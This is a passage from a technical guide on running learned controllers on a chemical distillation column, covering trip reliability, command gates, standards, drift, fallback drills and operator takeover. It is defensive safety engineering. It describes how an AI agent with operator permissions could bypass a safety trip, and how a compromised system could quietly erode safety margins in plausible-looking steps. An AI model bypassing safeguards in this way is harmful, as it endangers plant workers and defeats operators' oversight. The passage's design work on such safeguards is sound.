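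The reason lies in how trips fail. A stuck shut-off valve gives no sign of its condition until a technician tests it or the plant needs it. Let λ be the yearly rate of such hidden failures, T the time between tests and D the number of demands a year. The column overfills if a demand arrives after a hidden failure and before the next test, which happens

F = λ·[1 − (1 − e^(−DT))/(DT)]

times a year. Suppose λ is 0.02 and a technician tests the trip every year. Each hidden failure then lasts six months on average, so the trip is out of action 1% of the time and fails once in 100 demands, as before. The table shows how many times a year the column overfills.

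| Demands a year | Simple product, D × 0.01 | Yearly test | Test every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0043 | 0.0023 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.011 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.016 |

The simple product is far too high at ten demands a year, because the column cannot overfill more often than the trip breaks. But nearly every hidden failure leads to an accident, since a demand usually occurs before the technician's next test. Testing twice as often halves the risk when demands are rare, but here it lowers the risk by only about a tenth. A larger reduction would require a trip that breaks less often or detects its own faults. It would be better to withdraw the learned controller, because a column that needs its last protection ten times a year is poorly controlled.

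### Parts and people in common

This arithmetic assumes that the cause of a demand does not also disable the trip. In an article on shared equipment, Kenexis describes how one device can do both. A single transmitter measures the flow through a fired heater's tubes for both the flow controller and the logic that shuts off the fuel when the flow is too low. If the reading freezes above the setpoint, the controller keeps closing the valve, which reduces the flow through the tubes, but the shutdown logic receives the same false reading and does not shut off the fuel.

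The column would have the same fault if its level loop and trip shared a transmitter that stuck at 49%. The PI controller would receive a constant error of one point and keep closing the outflow valve. After about two hours, the real level would be dangerously high, above 90%, while the screen still showed 49%. Neither the trip nor an alarm on the same transmitter would activate. If the transmitter stuck this way once in 50 years, the column would overfill 0.02 times a year, 20 times the rate with a separate trip.

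A real near miss with Rezabek's refinery heater followed a similar pattern, though it involved no learned system. The rising temperature switched off the controller that should have cut the fuel.

According to Emerson Automation Experts, a supplier's site, the relevant clause bars normal control from using a safety device whose failure would both upset the control and create a demand on the safety system, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. Kenexis adds that the analysis must show mathematically that the dangerous failure rate of the device and its loop is lower than the accident frequency the owner can tolerate. A second transmitter usually costs less than the analysis. The clause also applies to valves. If the learned controller throttled the column's feed with the same valve that the trip closes, a valve stuck open could overfill the column and prevent the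 trip from stopping the feed.

Learned controllers add a less visible form of sharing between control and safety systems. Engineers may give a neural network every level reading in the plant, including the one from the trip's own transmitter, and training may make the network rely mostly on that reading because its transmitter is the best maintained. The wiring diagram would not show this reliance. An error in that transmitter could then cause the controller to act wrongly and also keep the trip from detecting the dangerous level. The simplest precaution is to leave the trip's sensors out of the controller's inputs and, outside the trip itself, use them only to cross-check the other sensors.

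Separate instruments can still fail for a common reason. For example, the same deposit can plug two sensors on one vessel. A power failure is harmless if the trip valve closes without power, but not if the reactor needs a running cooling pump to stay safe. The safety system and the DCS also exchange data over a network. Most of it flows from the safety system to the operator's screen, but Kenexis notes that reset and bypass commands routinely go the other way, and a bypass disables a safety function. A language-model agent with an operator's permissions might therefore be able to switch off the trip. Koelemij would forbid AI and optimisation systems from changing trip settings or shutdown logic, or bypassing safeguards. Requiring a physical switch to enable every bypass would enforce part of that rule, whatever software runs on the network.

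People can also introduce the same fault into both the control system and the safety system. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group for functional safety, compares safety systems from a different vendor with ones integrated with the DCS. Using different vendors and design teams gives some assurance against common faults. With an integrated system, the same person may engineer and modify both the controls and the safety system, so the owner needs separate teams, documents and procedures. Without that separation, an engineer who misunderstands how the column behaves could write the same mistake into the simulator, the gate and the trip.

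### Where to put the gate

A gate in the DCS can be credited with reducing risk by a factor of 10 at most, and with no reduction if the failure that produces the bad command also disables the gate. This is a particular concern when the learned controller and the gate run in the same station, as they could in CENTUM R7.02. A standby processor does not solve this, because IEC 61511 does not treat it as independent of the main one. The two share firmware and the mechanism that switches between them, and the standby takes over only if the main processor's fault is detectable.

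Moving the gate into the safety system's hardware would make it more trustworthy but much harder to change. Any function on that hardware that could interfere with a trip has to meet the requirements of the most demanding trip it could affect. This is feasible for a range limit that takes a few lines of code and rarely changes, but unrealistic for a gate that simulates the next half hour with a model that engineers retune every month. Marszal warns that treating all of normal control as a safety system makes a plant practically impossible to run, because each new setpoint would need formal approval.

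A sensible division would keep the detailed gate in the DCS and claim little or no risk reduction for it. One or two simple limits, such as the highest steam flow the column can withstand, could go in the safety system.

### Upsets the trip was not designed for

A trip's failure rate of once in 100 demands applies only to the demands its designers considered. Suppose liquid reaches the column's lowest tray when the level is 100%. With the outflow valve shut, the trip cuts the feed at 90%, and liquid draining from the trays adds 6 points before the level stops at 96%. If a learned controller has also cut the steam, the level rises twice as fast, so it gains 12 points over the same period and reaches 102% even though every part of the trip has worked.

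A few such demands dominate the risk. If one demand in ten is of this kind, and there are 0.5 demands a year, the column overfills

0.5 × (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.055

times a year. That is once in 18 years, compared with once in 200 if all the demands were ordinary ones. A more reliable trip would barely help. Engineers would have to lower the trip point, say to 85%, or stop the learned controller from cutting the steam when the level is high.

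Other errors may create a hazard that has no trip. Suppose the column's old control sequence always reduced the steam slowly. A learned controller that shuts off the steam abruptly while the condenser is at full cooling could condense the vapour so fast that the pressure falls below atmospheric, and the vessel might buckle or draw in air. The level trip does not respond to pressure. The original hazard study may have excluded this case because the old sequence made it practically impossible, but that reason no longer holds once the sequence is replaced. Before handing over any valve, engineers should search the study for every hazard it excluded because of how the old controls behaved.

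Koelemij describes a slower version, in which a compromised or badly directed system moves setpoints, delays maintenance and changes alarm priorities in steps that each look plausible. The plant then has less margin when an ordinary fault occurs. Independent trips still help if the system cannot change their settings, but they act late and only on the variables they measure.

### Learned components inside safety functions

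The opposite proposal is to use learning for protection as well as control. A learned detector might combine many measurements to recognise a developing hazard before any one of them reaches its trip point. The nearest thing to an international position is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces unchanged. The report is meant to help developers use AI in safety functions, and it acknowledges that some existing safety standards explicitly forbid this.

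The report sorts applications by how close the AI is to the safety function. Level A is AI inside a running safety function, and level B is AI that only helps engineers develop one. Level C is AI outside the function that can still affect it indirectly, and level D is AI that is segregated so that it cannot affect the function. The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards fully cover Class I, while Class II needs additional verification methods. No adequate methods were known for Class III when the report came out. Deep-learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III.

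An ordinary learned controller is probably at level C, because the report's example for that level is an AI technique that changes the demand rate on a safety system. The usual argument for relying on independent trips leaves out two consequences of this. First, for levels A to C, the report's scheme covers only AI that finishes learning before it enters service, so it does not cover a policy that keeps training on the live plant. Second, a Class III controller lacks accepted methods even at level C, although it is not part of the trip. The scheme is an example and is not binding, but it is a good reason to include the learned controller in the safety analysis.

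The three nuclear regulators are more sceptical about AI in protection. They write that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance for most AI systems. Without that probability, an engineer cannot include a learned trip in the calculation that gave once in 1,000 years. The regulators suggest getting assurance from the surrounding design, using the simplest possible technology to limit what the AI can do. They do not rule out AI where failure would be serious, and expect that better verification methods may come. CNSC, the Canadian regulator, and its partners released the paper on 5 September 2024 and state in it that it is neither a requirement nor guidance.

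Koelemij is stricter and would keep protection deterministic and entirely outside the AI. The joint guidance of December 2025 is almost as strict about language models. Supporters of learned protection can answer that a fixed trip is predictable but cannot respond to anything it does not measure, as the steam example shows.

Letting a learned detector shut the column down, but not prevent or delay the conventional trip, would satisfy most of what both sides want. The owner would claim no risk reduction for the detector, so nobody would need to know its failure probability. But a detector whose false alarms shut the column down twice a year would add two start-ups, which have hazards of their own, so it would be worth using only if it caught enough real upsets to justify the added risk.

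A more formal successor to TR 5469, the TS 22440 series, is being developed. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series covers AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect systems using AI, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. Process plants usually fall under the second case. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, will provide worked examples and was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

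### European rules

Under European law, whether an AI system has a safety function depends on its intended purpose, rather than on what it affects, as in TR 5469. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which helps to determine whether a system counts as high-risk. Under one of its recitals, a system fulfils a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, but not if it is intended solely for performance optimisation or automation. A controller sold to save steam therefore has no safety function in this sense, even if it increases the demands on a trip fivefold. According to Le Fil IA, however, an optimiser can still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger health or safety.

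The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Chemical production is not on the list, but a gas plant that feeds a public network might be covered. The high-risk rules were generally due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the date that regulation entered into force. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

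SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that the AI Act no longer applies directly to products under the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission can instead add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI under that regulation, which is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. A distillation column is not really a machine, but the pumps and compressors connected to it are, so a learned controller supplied as part of a compressor could come under different rules from one that runs the column.

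## Keeping the division sound over years of operation

The safety analysis, the limits and the guard's switching level are all based on the column as it was when engineers measured it. Over time the plant changes, the fallback goes unused and operators lose practice. The division of authority can then become unsafe or unprofitable even though nobody has changed the learned controller.

### A plant that no longer matches the training data

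CISA and its partner agencies list model drift among the risks of AI in industrial plants and note that changing a production process can cause it. According to Smart Industry's *Where AI belongs in OT and why secure integration matters*, a drifting model can keep producing confident outputs that look accurate, so operators may not notice the drift.

The effect of new feedstock is especially easy to miss on the example column, because a base temperature of 110 °C indicates a certain purity only for a particular mixture. A heavier feed might need 112 °C to reach the same purity. A learned controller that holds 109 °C to save steam would then make an unsellable product while every temperature looked normal. Only a laboratory sample or an analyser would reveal the problem.

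Replacing a valve causes more trouble when the learned controller moves it directly than when a PI controller does. If a new outflow valve passes 50% more liquid at every opening, it needs to be 27% open instead of 40% to hold the level steady. A PI controller's integral term brings the valve to the new position, but a learned policy that keeps it at 40%, as it did with the old valve, makes the level fall by half a percentage point a minute.

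Retuning a loop can also disturb the controller above it. If a technician raises the temperature loop's time constant from two minutes to five, the loop's response is only 86% complete after ten minutes. The learned controller then corrects for a shortfall that would soon have disappeared on its own.

Fouling is harder to detect because it develops slowly. Suppose the exchanger that warms the column's feed fouls, and the column needs 2% more steam than the learned controller's model predicts. The hourly prediction error normally has a standard deviation of 3%. An alarm that waits for two errors in a row above three standard deviations, or 9%, would take more than a year on average to react. A cumulative sum, a quality-control method from the 1950s, is much faster:

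S_new = max(0, S_old + e − 1),

where e is the latest error in per cent, positive when the column uses more steam than predicted. Small errors in the same direction add up, while random ones mostly cancel. With an alarm at S = 30, the method detects the 2% shift after about 29 hours and gives a false alarm about once in ten months. These figures assume that the hourly errors are independent. Real ones often are not, so engineers should set the threshold from plant records.

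Engineers should respond to this alarm by inspecting the plant first. If they retrain the model while the exchanger is fouled, they hide a maintenance problem, and the model becomes wrong again after someone cleans the exchanger.

### When retraining counts as a plant modification

Process plants usually require a formal review before anyone alters equipment, procedures or control logic, a practice called management of change. Like-for-like replacements are normally exempt, but a retrained policy does not qualify, even if its inputs, outputs and limits stay the same, because it may respond differently in any state.

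A workable rule is to review every change that could alter the command the controller sends in a given state. This includes new network weights, rescaled inputs and a reworded prompt, but not a restart of the same version. A controller that retrained itself every night would need a daily review, so training offline and installing new versions a few times a year is more practical.

A supplier can also change the controller. CISA and its partners advise owners to specify AI features in the contract, including when the operator can disable them. Suppliers should disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. If a language model runs on a supplier's servers, the contract should also fix the model's version, because an unannounced update would bypass the plant's review.

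Changes to the plant also need a review, because they can make the guard's settings wrong. Suppose a larger feed pump lets the column's level rise by up to 1.2 percentage points a minute instead of 1. The guard's switching level should then drop from 81% to 85 − 1.2 × 4 = 80.2%, but the engineer who orders the pump may not know that the guard exists. The table lists what a review of the column should repeat.

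| Change | What it may invalidate | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the learned controller | Its response in any state | Comparison with the old version, simulator tests, a trial period without control |
| Larger pump or valve | Fastest rise in level, effect of each valve move | Switching-level calculation, timing of the fallback |
| Retuned temperature loop | The ten-minute interval between moves | Step test of the loop |
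| New feedstock | Link between temperature and purity | Laboratory comparison, simulator tests with the new feed |

Engineers can compare the old and new versions with little effort by running both on 10,000 stored plant states, including every recorded upset, and examining the cases where the proposed targets differ by more than 1 °C. They still need the simulator, because a stored state does not show what would happen after the new version's first move.

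Keeping the old version of a learned controller makes it easy to undo a bad update, but only while the plant still resembles the one the old version was trained for. After a valve replacement, going back to the old version could be worse than keeping the faulty update, and the conventional fallback would be the safer choice.

### A fallback that seldom runs

The better the learned controller works, the less often anyone uses its fallback. A valve may stiffen, or a technician may change a mode setting, and nobody finds out until the fallback next has to take over. If a hidden fault like this appears once every two years on average, the fallback is out of order about 21% of the time with yearly tests and 2% with monthly tests.

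A planned handover in steady conditions tests the transfer, and letting the fallback run the column for a day also tests its tuning. Neither shows whether the fallback can rescue the column, so every few months engineers should repeat the timed test of the fallback from a level of 60%.

The record of each test should include the feed rate, the starting level and valve positions, any jump in valve position, the peak level, the time needed to stop the rise, the mode each loop reached, and the time of the operator's first action. Most of this is already in the control system's logs, so the extra work is small.

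The trend in test results matters as much as whether each test passes. Suppose four quarterly tests on the column take 2.4, 2.6, 2.7 and 2.9 minutes. All four pass because the guard allows three minutes, but a straight line through the results predicts just over three minutes at the next test. The engineers should therefore repair the valve or lower the switching level now.

Running the conventional controller for one day in every 14 would lose about 7% of the learned controller's savings, but it would give the plant 26 days a year of fresh data on how large those savings are. The commercial cooling trials applied the same principle by alternating controllers daily. If the savings have disappeared, the simplest remedy is to switch the learned controller off.

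### Operators in simulated takeovers

Short simulator experiments offer the nearest evidence on how well people take over a chemical plant. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, recruited 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant, and analysed data from 87. The participants had to respond to three faults:

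- The automatic pressure control of a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to set the nitrogen valve by hand.
- The main nitrogen supply failed, and the participant had to switch to a slow-starting backup and reduce the pump's power in the meantime.
- A cooling fault set off a flood of alarms, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating until the 18th minute, by which time a field operator was assumed to have fixed the fault.

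One group had a plain alarm list and paper procedures. A second had prioritised alarms, a third also had procedures on screen, and a fourth also had an AI adviser that detected faults early and suggested steps suited to the situation.

During the first two faults, participants with the AI adviser reacted and recovered faster than the third group and had fewer alarms. During the alarm flood, the only significant difference was that they acknowledged more alarms. Prioritising the alarms was the only change from one group to the next that significantly reduced failures, in this case failures to keep the reactor below its highest temperature alarm (p = 0.034). That result is tentative because, with about 30 tests in each comparison, one or two would look significant by chance. Still, alarm priorities cost little and keep working if the AI fails.

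Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, used the same simulator to compare people with and without the adviser. They report 47 participants, but their groups of 23 and 25 add up to 48. Their two groups had the same kinds of support as the third and fourth groups above, so the studies may share participants and should not count as independent evidence.

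The adviser combined a probabilistic model, which identified the fault and the next step, with a reinforcement-learning agent, which suggested an exact control setting. If that setting fell outside the reasonable range given by the probabilistic model, the screen showed only the range. People with the adviser reacted faster and reported a lower workload, but the plant recovered about equally well in both groups. Those with the adviser also scored lower on situational awareness, although the paper's abstract reports an increase. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the suggestions than at the procedures.

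The two papers report conflicting results on overall performance. Amazu and colleagues found performance better with the adviser for the first two faults, while Abbas and colleagues, who averaged the scores over all three faults, found it worse.

These experiments measured how much advice helps inexperienced people, not how much skill operators lose over several years. The adviser also kept working throughout. In a real takeover, the fault that stops the learned controller may also stop its advice. An operator who has been watching the suggestions may then know less about the plant than one who never had them.

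A long run of success probably makes this worse. *Human control of AI systems* explains that operators trust an AI system more the longer it performs well, which is a concern after four good years like those at ENEOS.

Operators who take over also need to know the equipment's modes. Harel, in *AI Challenges in Emergency Control Design*, recounts how the supertanker Torrey Canyon ran aground in 1967. The crew tried to steer away from a reef by hand, but the wheel had no effect because someone had moved a lever to a maintenance mode that disconnected the wheel from the rudder. A manual test on the column should therefore confirm that the valve moves when the operator enters a new position.

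### When the operator and the controller disagree

A well-practised operator may still disagree with the learned controller. Wen (2023), in *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, defines human–AI conflict as a difference between the two in observation, interpretation or action. On the column, they differ in observation if the operator's gauge shows a level of 60% while the controller's sensor reads 50%. If both instruments read 60%, the operator might suspect a stuck valve while the controller treats the level as a useful reserve, which is a difference in interpretation. If one then opens the outflow valve and the other closes it, they differ in action.

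Wen traces the difference in observation to four causes:

x_A − x_H = (f_S + f_C) − (f_H + f_I)

Here x_A is the value the AI reads and x_H is the value the person reads. The errors come from sensor faults (f_S), cyberattacks (f_C), human mistakes (f_H) and sabotage (f_I). The equation also implies that the two values can match and both be wrong. If the sensor reads three points low and the operator misreads the gauge by the same amount in the same direction, the difference between the values is zero.

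For actions, the measure is the distance between the two sets of commands:

d = √Σ(u_A − u_H)²

If the controller would set the outflow valve to 62% and the steam valve to 35%, and the operator would set them to 48% and 30%, the distance is about 15 percentage points. For interpretations, Wen compares the probabilities that the AI and the person assign to each possible explanation. The risk is R = P·S, where the probability of conflict P rises from 0 to 1 with the distance d, and the severity is S = e^d − 1. The severity depends heavily on the units. A distance of 15 points gives a severity of more than three million, but the same distance written as 0.15 gives 0.16.

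In *Assessment of Situation Awareness Conflict Risk between Human and AI*, Wen, Amin and colleagues (2023) applied a version of the method to a simulated vessel that separates oil from gas. The oil level had to stay at 0.5 m. A PID controller using an electronic level sensor stood in for the AI, and a proportional controller using a separate gauge stood in for the operator.

In the 3,000-second simulation, small measurement errors between 500 and 1,500 seconds left the risk below 0.5, the level at which the researchers recommend action. A sensor fault then produced readings that were mostly too high, so the controller drove the real level down and the risk rose sharply. From 2,000 seconds, a logic error also changed the controller's gain, and the risk rose further. After 2,500 seconds, the simulated operator had fixed the sensor but misunderstood the remaining fault and overreacted. The level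 record looked much like that of an ordinary equipment fault, so an operator might not suspect the controller's logic.

The risk scores are hard to rely on because they depend on a parameter the researchers chose. Just after the logic error began, the distance between the two interpretations was 0.006% of its maximum. Assuming the inverse beta formula takes the distance as a share of the maximum, it turns this into a conflict probability of about 62% with the parameter α set to 20. With α = 2, the probability would be 0.8%. The study also involved no real operators and no learned controller, and a plant cannot measure the probabilities in an operator's mind.

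Wen and Khan (2024), in *A risk-based model for human-artificial intelligence conflict resolution in process systems*, then adapt strategies for settling disputes between people to disputes between people and AI, and choose the one with the lowest calculated risk. If that risk is as sensitive to the chosen parameters as the earlier score, the choice of strategy is also sensitive to them.

The three definitions are more useful than the scores. A plant can compare the controller's level sensor with an independent gauge, compare its commands with the operator's, and ask operators to note why they overrode it. If operators note the same suspicion several times over a month, engineers have a specific fault to look for.

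The plant also needs a rule for whose decision stands when people and automation disagree. Wen argues that AI should not have priority over people, and suggests that a third person could settle some disputes. Harel would let automation override people only when an accident is imminent. Both rules can be applied to the column. The operator can always overrule the learned controller, the trip can override both, and the shift supervisor can settle disputes when there is time.

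### Proving that people can take over

*Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, a forum post, proposes that chemical plants demonstrate, rather than assume, that they could currently run under stress for 72 hours without AI. Written triggers, such as corrupted inputs, an approaching trip limit or an operator's suspicion, would limit the AI to giving advice or switch it off. Console operators could do this without asking a remote AI team. The plant would set a target, such as reaching stable operation without AI within 30 minutes, and test it in drills. After a fallback, the AI would regain control only once engineers had found the cause and compared its proposals with the operators' decisions for a while.

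The post illustrates the idea with an imagined exercise on a distillation column that has been under AI control for three years. The participants expect to stabilise the column within 15 to 30 minutes but need considerably longer, and a junior operator has never run it without the optimiser. Because the exercise is invented, it doesn't show how common the problem is.

Running "without AI" means different things at different plants. If the learned controller only sets the example column's temperature target, switching it off leaves every PI loop running, and the operator has to choose one target. At Yokkaichi, a person has to take over two valves, so drills matter much more there.

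One reader of the post asked for a cost-benefit analysis of each extra drill, which the author had not considered. *Idea safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI* notes that shutting down AI systems that do important work could be very costly. Drills on a live plant can also cause the kind of upset they are meant to prepare for.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a yearly 72-hour drill on the column costs $1,500 in lost savings and $1,500 in extra staff. It also carries a 1% chance of causing a $200,000 shutdown, which adds an expected $2,000 and brings the yearly cost to $5,000. If practice lowers the chance of a shutdown during a real loss of the AI from 30% to 10%, it saves an expected $40,000 each time. The drill then pays for itself if the AI fails unexpectedly more than once in eight years.

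For a reactor that can overheat, the harm from an accident during the drill could outweigh every other consideration. Operators can practise the dangerous parts on a simulator, where each fault takes less than 20 minutes, and use the live plant only to practise steady running. The live drill should also have a stopping rule, such as the column's level leaving the 40% to 60% range.

### An authority record for the column

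The one-page record below uses invented values to show the column's arrangements for the learned controller that sets the temperature target. Permission to use the controller expires automatically if a test or review is overdue, so a busy plant cannot keep using it by postponing the checks.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Base-temperature target only; no access to valves, alarms, interlocks or trip settings |
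| Version | 3.2, trained on the plant as it was in October 2026 |
| Limits | 108–112 °C; at most 0.5 °C every 10 minutes; no reduction while the outflow valve is more than 90% open |
| Permitted states | Steady running, level 30–70%, no active alarm |
| Owner | Unit production manager; the control engineer maintains the controller and this record |
| Who may switch it off | Any console operator, without giving a reason |
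| Fallback | Temperature loop in automatic; target returns to 110 °C at the permitted rate |
| Return to service | Operator only, after at least one hour, with the level between 40% and 60% |
| Handover tests | Planned handover every month; conventional control one day in 14; timed recovery from 60% every quarter |
| Operator practice | Simulator session every six months; one 72-hour run without AI each year |
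| Conflict alarms | Level sensor and gauge differ by 3 points for 5 minutes; DCS alters or blocks 3 of the last 6 commands |
| Drift alarm | Cumulative steam error reaches 30 |
| Review dates | 1 June and 1 December each year, and after any change to the feed, pumps, valves or loop tuning |
| Withdraw at once | Two interlock activations in an hour, a failed handover, or an unapproved change of version |
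| Withdraw pending review | Recovery slower than 3 minutes, an unexplained drift alarm, an overdue test, or no measurable saving over six months |
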